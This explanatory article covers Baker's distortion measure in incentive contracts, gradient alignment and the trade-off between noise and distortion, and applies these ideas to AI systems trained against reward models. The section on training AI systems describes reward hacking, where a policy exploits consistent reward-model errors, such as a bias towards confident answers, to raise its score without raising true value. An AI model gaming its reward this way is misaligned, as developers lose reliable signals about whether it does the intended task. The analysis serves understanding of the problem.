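# Baker's distortion measure: judging whether a proxy's gradient follows true value, in contracts and in trained AI systems

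## Performance measures, noise and distortion

Baker's distortion measure comes from the economics of incentive contracts, which studies how employers can pay people so that they do useful work. It describes how far a performance measure, such as monthly sales or a test score, departs from what the employer wants when workers change what they do. The economist George Baker developed the idea in two papers on incentive pay, published in 1992 and 2002. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers train many AI systems to score well on a reward that stands in for the behaviour they want, which can depart from that behaviour much as a sales figure can depart from profit.

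### Paying on a substitute

A firm hires people for the value their work brings, such as profit over several years or customers who come back. This is true value (V). Firms can seldom pay on V directly, because it arrives late, many people contribute to it, and much of it is never measured in a form both sides could check. They instead pay on something they can count, which in contracts is called a performance measure. A more general term that also suits AI is proxy (P), which is whatever the designer rewards in place of true value.

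The worker can do a little more or a little less of various actions, such as phoning old customers or checking an order before it ships. The marginal response of a quantity to an action is how much the quantity changes when the worker does slightly more of that action and leaves the rest alone. An extra hour on the phone, for example, might raise sales a good deal and profit a little. V and P each have their own list of marginal responses, with an entry for every action. Such a list is called a gradient, and it can be pictured as an arrow pointing towards the mix of actions that raises the quantity fastest.

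Incentive strength, written b, is the extra reward for one more unit of the proxy, P. A commission of ten cents per dollar of sales is a piece rate with a b of 0.10. Doubling b gives the worker a reason to push harder on whatever raises sales, but it doesn't change which actions raise sales, because that depends on the gradient of P.

A proxy also varies for reasons unrelated to the worker's actions. Noise is the part of this variation that arises by chance, anew at each measurement. A standard example is the machine repairman in Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). His diligence determines how long a machine will run on average, but a machine can still fail on its first morning even if he was careful.

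### The older view: noise as the main defect

*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2004) reports that the original models of incentive pay emphasized noise, and only later models considered that a measure might steer people wrongly. The early models assume that most people are risk-averse, meaning they would rather have a certain $50,000 than a coin toss between $30,000 and $70,000. Pay based on a noisy measure is a similar gamble, so an employer who uses one has to raise average pay to make the job acceptable.

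Holmstrom analysed the resulting trade-off in general terms. The employer cannot see the worker's effort. Both sides see only a payoff that depends on effort and luck, and they must agree in advance how to share it. A flat wage protects the worker from luck but gives them no financial reason to work hard. Tying pay fully to the payoff provides that reason, but it exposes a risk-averse worker to luck. The best available contract is a compromise that leaves both sides worse off than they would be if the employer could observe effort directly, an outcome economists call first-best.

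This account depends on the worker's dislike of risk. If the worker does not mind risk, hidden effort need not cause any loss, a point that Holmström took from earlier work by Milton Harris and Artur Raviv. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the solution, in which the employer in effect rents the business to the worker for a fixed fee. The worker keeps whatever the work brings in beyond the fee and therefore chooses effort as an owner would. The lecture also sets out a simple model in which pay rises in a straight line with the measure. The best incentive strength in this model falls as the measure gets noisier and as the worker minds risk more. A manager guided by the model would look for precise measures and tie pay only weakly to imprecise ones.

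Noise is a reason to rely less on a measure, but not to discard it. Holmstrom proved that any additional signal about what the worker did is worth using, however noisy, as long as it costs nothing to collect and to write into the contract.

The evidence for the trade-off between risk and incentives is weaker than its prominence in the theory suggests. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected studies of how the strength of incentive pay varies with risk. Of eleven studies of executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, as the theory predicts, three found stronger incentives, and five found no significant relationship. Studies of sharecroppers and franchised shops found stronger incentives in riskier settings. Prendergast argues that firms in uncertain settings do not know what the worker should do, so they delegate the decisions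 and pay on results. He gives the example of a construction company with project managers in Canada and Armenia. In Canada, where the company knows the business, it pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, where it does not, it ties pay to the project's profit. Workers may still dislike risk, but these findings suggest that noise alone is a poor guide to how firms choose what to pay on.

He adds that paying on results in an uncertain setting works only if the firm has a good measure of results. If the Armenian manager can doctor the accounts more easily than the Canadian one, the argument can reverse, and the company may do better to tie the Armenian manager's pay less closely to the measure.

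### What Baker changed

Two assumptions rule out this kind of problem in the basic model. First, the worker can vary only effort, so a measure that rises with effort cannot push the worker in the wrong direction. Second, the contract divides the employer's own payoff, so both parties observe what the employer cares about, although luck adds noise to it.

In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) dropped the second assumption by modeling a contract that pays on a measure P other than the employer's objective V. He showed that such contracts generally fail to reach first-best even when the worker does not mind risk. Renting the job to the worker no longer solves the problem, because the worker would then maximize P instead of V.

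One of Baker's applications was paying salespeople a commission on revenue. In a hypothetical example, two firms each want profit, pay salespeople 10% of revenue, and record revenue to the cent.

In firm A, the salesperson sells one product at a fixed price of $100, and each unit costs the firm $60 to make and deliver, whatever the salesperson does. An hour spent phoning existing customers sells one unit, which brings in $100 of revenue and $40 of profit before commission. An hour spent visiting new customers sells two units, which bring in $200 of revenue and $80 of profit. Revenue is larger than profit, but it is undistorted because every action that raises revenue raises profit in the same proportion. A salesperson trying to maximize revenue will therefore spend the day exactly as one trying to maximize profit would.

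In firm B the salesperson can affect unit cost. He can sell the standard product, or win a larger order by promising custom fittings and overnight delivery, which the factory has to pay for. An hour spent selling the standard product brings in $100 of revenue at a cost of $60, and an hour spent selling the custom version brings in $150 at a cost of $145. His commission is $10 for the standard hour and $15 for the custom hour, so he sells custom. After commission, the firm loses $10 on that hour, when it would have earned $30 if he had sold the standard product.

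Firm B's revenue figures are as cheap to collect and as precise as firm A's, and both would pass an audit for accuracy. The distortion is a mismatch between how the salesperson's actions affect revenue and how they affect profit, so finding it requires some knowledge of the effects on profit as well as the revenue figures. Collecting more data does not remove the distortion, because the incentive to favour custom orders is there every day, while lucky orders even out over a year.

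Distortion is a difference in direction between the proxy's gradient and true value's gradient. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises any performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion can be measured by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, called gradient alignment from here on. Gradient alignment is 1 when the gradients point the same way, as in firm A, 0 when they are perpendicular, and negative when pursuing the proxy reduces true value.

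Holmström gives an even simpler case in his lecture. A worker has two activities, and the measure counts both equally and without noise, but the employer values only the first. Paying on the measure encourages both activities, so the employer pays for some work that is worth nothing to it, and this waste grows as the incentive gets stronger. Holmström suggests thinking of the second activity as manipulation and gives the example of Wells Fargo. The American bank rewarded branch managers for selling more products to its customers and tightened the targets over time, until some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts counted towards bonuses and earned the bank about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström judges that the damage to its reputation cost it far more.

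The warning predates Baker. Holmström cites a 1975 article by Steven Kerr on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, had also formalised it, with a model of a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Prendergast (1999) credits their work and Baker's with the general lesson that paying for some tasks draws effort away from the rest, and notes the resulting prediction that firms will tend to avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs.

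Firms seem to consider distortion when they design pay. Gibbs and colleagues surveyed managers at car dealerships about the measures used to set their bonuses. The survey covered each measure's risk, its openness to manipulation, and two kinds of distortion (whether it encouraged short-term thinking and whether it encouraged cooperation). Dealerships appeared to tie the main bonus to the best available measure on these counts, and to use second and third bonuses partly to make up for its faults. These are the managers' own ratings, which may not match how the measures affected profit. Gibbs and colleagues also point out that firms sometimes choose a narrower measure because it is less noisy, and that the narrowness creates or worsens distortion.

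In Baker's 1992 model, the worker learns something about the situation after signing the contract and before acting. A measure can therefore be reliable on most days and misleading on a few, and the worker knows which days those are.

### Training an AI system on a reward

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, assigns a probability to each of the many possible answers to a prompt. Viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities, the model is called a policy. In training on a reward, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

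In a game, the training score can be the points won. No such count exists for whether an explanation is helpful or a summary fair, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives this as the reason developers moved to rewards learned from people. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which begins with a policy that already writes passable answers. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second system, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more confidently the reward model predicts which answer a person would choose. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores, so no person needs to judge each answer.

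Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) includes this step in its standard recipe. The weight on the reward relative to that penalty plays roughly the same role as a salesperson's commission rate.

The terms from contracts carry over easily to trained AI systems. The reward model's score is the proxy P, and true value V is what the developer intended, which is even harder to observe than a firm's long-run profit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) treats people's preferences as a real but unobserved function that the reward model approximates. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) denies that this kind of training has a true reward function, though it still describes human intent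 as what the reward model should match. The difference matters for Baker's test, which needs the gradient of V as well as that of P. Experimenters often avoid the problem by using a gold reward, a stand-in for true value that they can measure directly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adopts a set-up from earlier work in which a large reward model takes the place of the human judges and a smaller one learns to imitate it.

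Noise matters much less here than in contracts. Training of this kind maximises expected reward, so the policy is not risk-averse and needs no compensation for bearing risk. Noise still slows learning, because a noisy score takes more samples to learn from. Consistent errors in the score are more serious. Suppose the people who compared answers tended to prefer confident ones, because in their sample the confident answers were more often right. The reward model may then come to score confidence itself. It will add the same undeserved points each time it scores the same answer, and training can find and exploit this fixed reward error. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by behaviour that does not raise true value, or that lowers it, as Firm B's salesperson did with his custom fittings.

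The policy also acts after seeing the prompt, as Baker's worker acts after seeing the day's conditions. A reward model could therefore give higher scores to better answers about recipes but to worse answers about medicine, and training would then improve the policy's recipe answers while making its medical answers worse.

Training will make the policy do a little more of whatever raises its score, so Baker's question for a developer is whether the reward's gradient at the current policy points toward the intended behaviour. A developer can easily check whether a reward model agrees with people on a set of stored answers, but that check doesn't answer Baker's question. Firm B's accountant could likewise have found that revenue and profit rose together in most months without answering it.

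## Calculating how distorted a measure is

Baker calculated the loss from a distorted measure in two settings. In his 1992 paper, the worker has one kind of effort, and its usefulness varies with circumstances that only he can see. In his 2002 paper, the worker has many tasks and the circumstances are fixed. Both settings lead to the same calculation, which depends mainly on the cosine between two gradients. We assume throughout that the worker does not mind risk, to separate distortion from noise.

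### The best rate when circumstances vary

The firm pays S + bP, where S is a fixed salary. After signing the contract but before acting, only the worker sees the conditions, which economists call the state of the world. For example, a repairman learns which machine is close to failing. The worker then chooses an amount of effort, e.

V and P both depend on effort and on the state, and Vₑ and Pₑ are their marginal responses to effort in a given state. *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk* (Autor, 2003), a lecture note for MIT students, gives Baker's derivation from this point.

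The worker moves last, so his choice comes first in the calculation. Effort costs him c(e) in money terms, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. One more unit of effort earns him b × Pₑ. He therefore works until the next unit would cost exactly what it earns, where c′(e) is the cost of that unit:

b Pₑ = c′(e)

V does not appear in this equation, so the worker puts in more effort in states where effort moves the proxy, whether or not that effort benefits the firm.

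The firm can then work out the best b. The salary S only divides the gains between the two sides. If the job leaves the worker better off than his next best option, the firm can lower S until he is just willing to accept, and S may even be negative, as when he rents the job. The firm therefore keeps the whole surplus, the value produced minus the cost of the effort, and wants the b that makes the average surplus largest. Let E[ ] stand for an average over states, weighted by how likely each is, and let e′ be the extra effort that a slightly higher b calls forth in a given state. Each unit of that extra effort adds Vₑ − c′(e) to the surplus. At the best b the gains in some states just offset the losses in others:

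E[(Vₑ − c′(e)) e′] = 0

Replacing c′(e) with b Pₑ, from the worker's own rule, and solving for b gives

b* = E[Vₑ e′] / E[Pₑ e′]

The remaining unknown is e′. Differentiating the worker's rule shows that e′ equals Pₑ divided by a term that combines how fast the cost of effort climbs and how fast the effect of effort on the proxy tails off. The derivation treats that term as the same in every state. This is exactly right if the marginal cost of effort rises in a straight line and the proxy does too, and otherwise an approximation. The term then cancels, which leaves Baker's formula:

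b* = E[Vₑ Pₑ] / E[Pₑ²]

As Autor points out, this is the slope of a regression line through the origin. In each state, b Pₑ is the reward the worker gets for a little more effort, and Vₑ is the reward he ought to get. The best b minimises the average squared gap between the two across all states. If the cancelled term does vary, the earlier formula with e′ still holds, and states in which effort responds strongly to pay count for more.

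The units of P are arbitrary, since a firm can count sales in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Baker fixes them by requiring E[Pₑ] = E[Vₑ], so that effort adds as much to the proxy as to value on average. A rate of 1 is then right on average. If the units of effort also make both averages equal to 1, the formula becomes

b* = (1 + ρ σᵥ σₚ) / (1 + σₚ²)

Here σᵥ and σₚ are the standard deviations of Vₑ and Pₑ across states, and ρ is the correlation between Vₑ and Pₑ. The quantity σᵥ measures how much the worker's private knowledge matters to the firm, because if Vₑ hardly changes, there is little reason to vary effort. If σₚ is large and ρ is small, the worker reacts strongly to differences between days that matter little to the firm. The firm then does best to lower the rate so that he reacts less, even though it loses some useful effort.

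### What a perfect contract requires

A fully informed owner would choose effort so that Vₑ = c′(e) in every state. The worker chooses it so that b Pₑ = c′(e). These choices match only if b Pₑ = Vₑ in every state, and since Pₑ and Vₑ have equal averages, b must be 1. A first-best contract therefore requires Pₑ = Vₑ in every state, not just on average.

This condition restricts only how V and P respond to effort, so their values can be far apart. Suppose P is a shop's gross margin on sales, and V is that margin minus rent and storm damage, which the manager cannot influence. In a bad year V might be -$200,000 while P is $50,000. Paying the manager on P still produces the right effort in every state, because an hour of their work adds the same amount to both.

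The best rate, b*, can exceed 1 even when the proxy is distorted, so it can't serve as a score for the measure with 1 as the top mark. Suppose effort adds 2 to value on half of all days and 18 on the other half, while it adds 8 and 12 to the proxy on the same days. Both average 10, as the scaling requires, and the formula gives 116/104, or about 1.12. The best rate is above 1 because effort's effect on the proxy varies less between days than its effect on value, and a higher rate makes up part of the difference. A distortion score has to separate the size of the responses from how well they match.

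### Two states, perfectly opposed

In Baker's example, two states are equally likely. Effort adds 10 to value and 5 to the proxy in the first state, and 5 to value and 10 to the proxy in the second. The two responses are perfectly negatively correlated, because the proxy responds most when value responds least.

Under the formula, the firm should still pay the worker for raising such a proxy. E[VₑPₑ] is 50, since 10 × 5 and 5 × 10 are both 50. E[Pₑ²] is the average of 25 and 100, which is 62.5. So b* = 50/62.5 = 0.8.

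For this example, Autor's note calculates only the rate. The arithmetic below adds an effort cost of ½e² to show how much of the possible surplus the contract recovers.

| | First state | Second state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of value, Vₑ | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Response of proxy, Pₑ | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| First-best effort | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| First-best surplus | 50 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| Effort when b = 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
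| Surplus when b = 0.8 | 32 | 8 | 20 |

The contract recovers 20/31.25, or 0.64, of the first-best surplus. A rate of 1, which the scaling might suggest, would give an average surplus of 18.75, because in the second state the worker would work so hard that the cost of his effort equaled the value it created.

The figure 0.64 is the square of 0.8, and 0.8 is also the cosine between the two sets of responses:

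cos θ = E[Vₑ Pₑ] / √(E[Vₑ²] × E[Pₑ²]) = 50 / 62.5 = 0.8

Statisticians call this cosine uncentred because the calculation does not subtract the averages first. A correlation does subtract them, so it measures only whether the two series are high in the same states. Here they never are, so the correlation is −1. But most of the value in this example comes from the averages, because effort is worth something in both states and a worker paid on the proxy makes an effort in both. The best rate equals the cosine here only because Vₑ and Pₑ are equally large overall. In the example with 2 and 18, the best rate was 1.12 but the cosine is 0.89.

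Autor explains the positive rate by saying that effort is productive on average. That is enough here, where effort never does harm, but not in general. The best rate has the same sign as E[VₑPₑ], which can be negative even when effort raises both value and the proxy on average. For example, if the responses of value were 3 and −1 and those of the proxy were −1 and 3, E[VₑPₑ] would be −3.

The correlation does matter if the firm can observe the worker's effort but not the state. Autor describes a contract for this case with two rates. One rate applies to the amount of P that his effort would produce on average, and the other to the difference between the actual P and that average. The best first rate is 1, and the best second rate is the slope of an ordinary regression of Vₑ on Pₑ. In the two-state example that slope is −1, so the firm pays for effort and deducts money when the proxy is higher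 than the effort would predict. One more unit of effort then earns the worker 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 in the first state and 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 in the second. These amounts equal the true value of his effort in each state, so the contract reaches first-best with the same proxy that recovered 0.64 under a single rate. A single rate wastes some of the proxy's information because the firm has to use it both to motivate effort overall and to vary effort with the state.

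### Many tasks and one angle

The 2002 model has no hidden circumstances. The worker chooses how much of each of several actions to do, a₁, a₂ and so on. Each action adds a fixed amount to value and a fixed amount to the proxy:

V = f·a + noise

P = g·a + noise

The gradient of true value is f = (f₁, f₂, …), and the gradient of the proxy is g. The product f·a means f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, solves the case of two tasks with an effort cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂².

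The worker gains b g₁ for each unit of the first action and b g₂ for each unit of the second, and he expands each until its marginal cost catches up. So he chooses a₁ = b g₁ and a₂ = b g₂, or a = bg for short. His actions always lie along the arrow g, and b decides only how far along it he goes. The expected surplus is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where |g| is the length of the arrow. It is largest at

b* = f·g / |g|² = |f| cos θ / |g|

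where θ is the angle between f and g. Gibbons reads this as two separate things, scaling and alignment. The ratio |f|/|g| corrects for a proxy that moves a lot when value moves a little. The cosine reduces the rate as the arrows draw apart, until at a right angle paying on the proxy achieves nothing and the best rate is zero.

Substituting b* back into the surplus gives ½|f|² cos² θ. A firm that could dictate the actions would choose a = f and get ½|f|². Distortion therefore leaves the firm with a fraction cos² θ of the maximum surplus, as in the two-state case. A gradient alignment of 0.9 preserves 81% of the surplus, 0.7 about half, and 0.5 a quarter.

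The cosine has a geometric explanation. The surplus from any set of actions a equals the first-best surplus minus half the squared distance between a and f. Paying on one proxy confines the worker to the line through the origin and g. The firm does best by bringing him to the point on that line closest to f, so its loss depends on the distance from f to the line, and therefore on the angle between f and g.

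Squaring the alignment removes its sign, so −0.8 gives 0.64, just as 0.8 does. But with the negative alignment, a firm gets that 0.64 only if it knows the gradients are opposed and pays for less of the proxy. If it assumes they agree, it loses money at any positive b.

Other models use the same measure of distortion. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, take the angle from Baker and derive the same best rate, except that the denominator has an extra term for risk, which is zero when the worker does not mind risk. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, studies a worker who cannot pay the firm, so the salary cannot go below zero. Because the firm can no longer recover what it pays in bonuses, it sets the bonus at half of f·g/|g|², and its profit falls to ½ cos² θ of the first-best profit. The factor of a half comes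 from the limit on payments, and a firm choosing between two proxies would still choose the one with the smaller angle.

### Why the two models are one

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask paper, published a year before Baker's, already contained the link. They observe that a worker who acts after seeing the state is choosing an amount of effort for each state that might arise, so effort on a busy day and effort on a quiet day can count as two tasks. A firm that cannot tell which state the worker was in is then in the same position as a firm that cannot tell which task he worked on. The two-state example becomes a job with f = (10, 5) and g = (5, 10), and the cosine between f and g is 100/125 = 0.8.

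Their model is broader than either of Baker's. It allows for several measures, tasks that compete for the worker's attention, and risk, though they note that risk aversion is not essential. Unlike the angle, it does not give a single number for a measure's quality.

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie approached the problem from accounting in 1994 and called the property congruity. According to Thiele, they showed that an incongruent measure misdirects effort even when every task has some value to the firm, because the worker still does the tasks in the wrong proportions. They called a task window dressing if it raises the measure but adds no value. Budde notes that congruity cannot be an issue in a model with a single action. With one action and one state, each gradient is a single number, so the two gradients can only point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

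Feltham and Xie also examined how to combine several measures, which can reduce distortion. Suppose f = (10, 5) again, and the firm has two measures: the proxy with gradient (5, 10) and one that counts only the first task, with gradient (1, 0). Their cosines with f are 0.80 and 0.89. Paying 0.5 on the first measure and 7.5 on the second gives a combined gradient of (2.5 + 7.5, 5), which is exactly f. Neither cosine alone shows that these two distorted measures can be combined into an undistorted one, which requires the firm to know both gradients well enough to choose the weights.

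### Correlated levels and aligned gradients

A proxy can rise and fall with profit and still be distorted, though a manager with years of records will be inclined to judge it by that correlation. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up this confusion, and gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the whole firm's share price. The two correlate because both fall in a recession and recover afterwards. But earnings reflect only what managers do for the short run, while the share price also reflects what they do for the long run. Managers paid on earnings therefore have a reason to neglect the long run, however closely the two measures track each other.

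A proxy can be highly correlated with true value even when their gradients are at right angles. Suppose a worker's first action affects only V and his second affects only P. Both measures also include the same market shock, with a standard deviation of 10, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the worker's actions stay the same from month to month, V and P have a correlation of 0.99. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a worker paid on P will spend all his effort on the second action, which adds nothing to V.

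Now suppose that V and P both have the gradient (3, 1), and that each has its own large shocks, with a standard deviation of 10. Past changes in the worker's effort moved both by only about 1. The correlation between V and P in the records is about 0.01, and an analyst would probably throw P out. But P is perfectly aligned with V, and a rate of 1 gives first-best effort if the worker does not mind large swings in his pay.

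The records can also mislead when there are no shocks. Let V = a₁ − a₂ and P = a₁ + a₂, where a₂ is some form of padding that no one has yet had a reason to do. In the past only a₁ varied, so V and P were perfectly correlated. Once the firm pays on P, the worker does equal amounts of both actions, so V does not change and the firm has paid for effort that achieved nothing. The correlation was correct for the actions people had taken, but the gradients differ along a₂, which no one had tried.

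Gibbons argues that a measure is valuable because it induces valuable actions, and he concludes that alignment matters more than noise. That conclusion is easy to reach in his model because the agent is risk-neutral, so noise does no harm. His claim about what makes a measure valuable does not depend on risk neutrality.

### How effort costs change the angle

Every angle so far assumes that the worker's cost is ½a₁² + ½a₂². Under this cost, both actions are equally easy to expand, and doing more of one doesn't make the other harder. Gibbons warns that this rules out actions that compete for the worker's attention. Real jobs rarely fit these assumptions, and correcting for this can reverse whether a proxy is judged good or bad.

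The general version replaces the simple cost with ½ a·Ma, where M is a square table of numbers. Its diagonal entries record how steeply the cost of each action climbs. The other entries record how much doing more of one action raises the cost of another. The worker now chooses a = b M⁻¹g, where the inverse table M⁻¹ converts the reward for each action into the amount of each action that results. Everything else goes through as before, with f·M⁻¹g in place of f·g:

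cos θ = f·M⁻¹g / √(f·M⁻¹f × g·M⁻¹g)

The surplus share is still the square of this cosine. When the actions do not interact, the change amounts to dividing each action's contribution by its cost figure before summing, so actions that are less costly to expand count for more.

In the manipulation case from Holmström's lecture, only the first action has value but the measure counts both, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). With equal costs, the cosine is 0.71 and the firm gets half of the first-best surplus. If manipulation becomes nine times as costly, perhaps because auditors now check the figures, the share rises to 0.9. If manipulation costs one-ninth as much as real work, the share falls to 0.1. The share changes even though V and P are the same in all three cases.

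Including the costs also makes the cosine independent of the units in which each action is measured. If manipulation is measured in units ten times as large, the same g becomes (1, 10), and its plain cosine with f falls from 0.71 to 0.10 even though the job has not changed. The cost figure for manipulation also becomes a hundred times as large, so the two effects cancel once costs are included. Thiele handles this by assuming that all activities share one unit and one cost, and notes that otherwise the best allocation depends on each task's contribution relative to its cost. Anyone who reports a gradient alignment without saying how hard each action is to change has made a similar assumption, intentionally or not.

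Baker's averages over states are an instance of the same formula. Effort in a state that rarely occurs has a small expected cost and small expected effects on value and on the proxy. Putting these into the formula gives E[VₑPₑ], with each state weighted by its probability. The alignment of a proxy therefore depends on how often each state occurs. If the first state in the two-state example occurred on nine days out of ten, the cosine would rise from 0.80 to 0.91, although the responses within each state would be the same.

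Competition between tasks has the largest effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it cannot. For a teacher who does not mind risk, their formula for the best rate on the test reduces to

b* = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more of each kind of teaching, C₁₂ is how much doing more of one raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how steeply the marginal cost of teaching higher-order thinking rises. This is the cost-adjusted formula for a measure that counts only the first task. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate exceeds B₁. If they compete, the best rate is below B₁ and can be negative. With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 3 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best rate is −0.5, although the test measures something of real value. The plain cosine is 0.32,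 which makes the measure look weak but usable, while the cost-adjusted cosine, with C₁₁ equal to C₂₂, is −0.19. Similarly, the plain cosine between revenue and profit over the two kinds of hour worked by Firm B's salesperson is 0.65, but in a fixed working day he can only swap one kind for the other, and each swap towards custom orders raises revenue and lowers profit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case in which a worker's burden depends only on his total attention, so he is indifferent about where it goes. In their example of home renovation, a homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without these. The best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, even for a builder who does not mind risk. A builder on a fixed price will attend to detail if the owner asks, but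 one with a bonus for speed will put all his attention into speed.

The worker may also have incentives from outside the contract. Kaarbøe and Olsen model an employee whose future pay depends on what others conclude about his talent, so he works to impress them as well as to earn the bonus. These other incentives add to bg, so the proxy should be compared with the part of f they leave uncovered. Suppose f = (10, 5) and the hope of promotion already gets the employee to do 5 units of the second task. A proxy that counts only the first task then exactly matches the remainder, (10, 0), although the proxy's cosine with f is 0.89. A proxy that matched f perfectly would do worse, because it would pay for more of a task he already does in the right amount. Kaarbøe and Olsen likewise find cases in which a distorted measure produces a larger surplus than an undistorted one.

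## Weighing noise against distortion

So far the worker has been indifferent to risk, so noise in the proxy has not reduced the surplus. If the worker dislikes risk, noise and distortion both reduce it, and one formula gives the size of each loss. Distortion is usually the worse problem, but a slightly distorted measure can be better than a very noisy one.

### One formula for both faults

In the earlier job with many tasks, a worker on rate b chooses the actions a = bg. The proxy now also varies by chance, with variance s (the average squared distance of a reading from its mean), so a bonus of b per unit of the proxy gives the worker's pay a variance of b²s. A risk-averse worker needs extra pay in return, called a risk premium. In the standard model, this premium is ½b²rs, where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk and is 0 if the worker doesn't mind it.

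The firm pays the premium through the salary, so the premium comes out of the surplus along with the cost of effort:

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² − ½b²rs

This is largest at

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rs)

which is the rate that Kaarbøe and Olsen derived, with the risk term kept in. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, writes the surplus at this rate as a product:

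best surplus = ½|f|² × cos² θ × 1 / (1 + rs/|g|²)

Here ½|f|² is the first-best surplus, cos² θ is the fraction that remains after distortion, and 1/(1 + rs/|g|²) is the fraction that remains after noise. Dividing s by |g|² makes the result independent of the proxy's units, because a firm that counts sales in half-dollars instead of dollars doubles g and quadruples s.

If both gradients have length 1, the best rate is cos θ/(1 + rs) and the contract recovers cos² θ/(1 + rs) of the first-best surplus. Halving the cosine therefore reduces the surplus as much as quadrupling 1 + rs, but only halves the rate. The best rate is 0.5 for both an aligned measure with rs = 1 and a noiseless measure with a cosine of 0.5, but the aligned measure recovers half of the first-best surplus and the distorted one a quarter. An outsider cannot tell from a low commission rate alone whether the firm's measure is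 noisy or distorted.

This may also help explain why the studies Prendergast collected found no consistent link between risk and incentive strength. Suppose one job has rs = 0.1 and a measure with a cosine of 0.5, and a riskier job has rs = 0.5 and a cosine of 0.95. The best rates are 0.45 and 0.63, so the riskier job has the stronger incentive. In a study that records risk but not alignment, this would look like evidence against the theory.

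The formula assumes that pay rises linearly with the measure. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, points out that even with a single task the best contract is generally not linear, and that economists justify the linearity assumption with further assumptions about the timing of decisions.

### How much noise offsets a bad angle

Consider two measures with gradients of length 1. One is perfectly aligned but noisy, and the other has no noise but a cosine of 0.5. The firm pays the best rate in every case, including the less noisy one added in the table. The distorted measure recovers a quarter of the first-best surplus. The aligned measure recovers 1/(1 + rs), which stays above a quarter until rs reaches 3.

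| | Aligned, rs = 1 | Aligned, rs = 3 | Noiseless, cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| True value produced | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Cost of effort | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Risk premium | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Surplus | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Share of first-best surplus | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the tie, both contracts produce the same true value at the same total cost. Three-quarters of that cost is compensation for risk under the noisy measure, while under the distorted measure all of it is the cost of effort, much of which goes into work the firm does not value.

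For any other cosine, the tie comes at rs = 1/cos² θ − 1 = tan² θ, which is about 10 for a cosine of 0.3, 3 for 0.5, 1.04 for 0.7 and 0.23 for 0.9.

An rs of 3 is easier to judge in money. Suppose a worker's ideal effort would create $40,000 of value a year and cost him the equivalent of $20,000, and that he would give up about $4,000 to avoid a coin toss between winning and losing $20,000. If the firm pays him on an aligned measure of the value he creates, rs/|g|² reaches 3 when luck gives that measure a standard deviation of about $77,000 a year. That is nearly twice the value his ideal effort would create, so a noiseless measure with a cosine of 0.5 would seldom be the better choice for him.

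The noisy measure ties with a noiseless measure that has a cosine of 0.9 when the noise has a standard deviation of about $22,000. In many jobs, luck makes results vary by that much. The claim that alignment matters more than noise therefore holds for badly distorted measures, but for mildly distorted ones it depends on how much luck there is and how much the worker minds it.

### What more measurement can fix

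For a worker who does not mind risk, the risk premium disappears and the formula reduces to the risk-neutral one, which also applies to AI training that maximises expected reward. The employer still loses the same fraction of the surplus to distortion.

A firm can also reduce noise by measuring more often. If n supervisors score the same work independently and the firm pays on the average score, the variance falls from s to s/n. When rs = 3, one aligned score recovers 25% of the first-best surplus, an average of four recovers 57%, and an average of twelve recovers 80%.

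Now suppose the supervisors all like polished presentation more than the firm does, and their scores have a cosine of 0.5 with true value. One score recovers about 6%, and twelve recover 20%. Adding more supervisors can never raise this above 25%, because every score contains the same preference for polish.

Averaging reduces only errors that differ from one reading to the next. A recession lowers all twelve of a salesperson's monthly figures, so adding them up does not remove its effect on his annual bonus. That effect is still noise, because his actions do not cause it and it does not change which actions raise his bonus, but the firm needs another way to remove it.

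### When the rate is too strong

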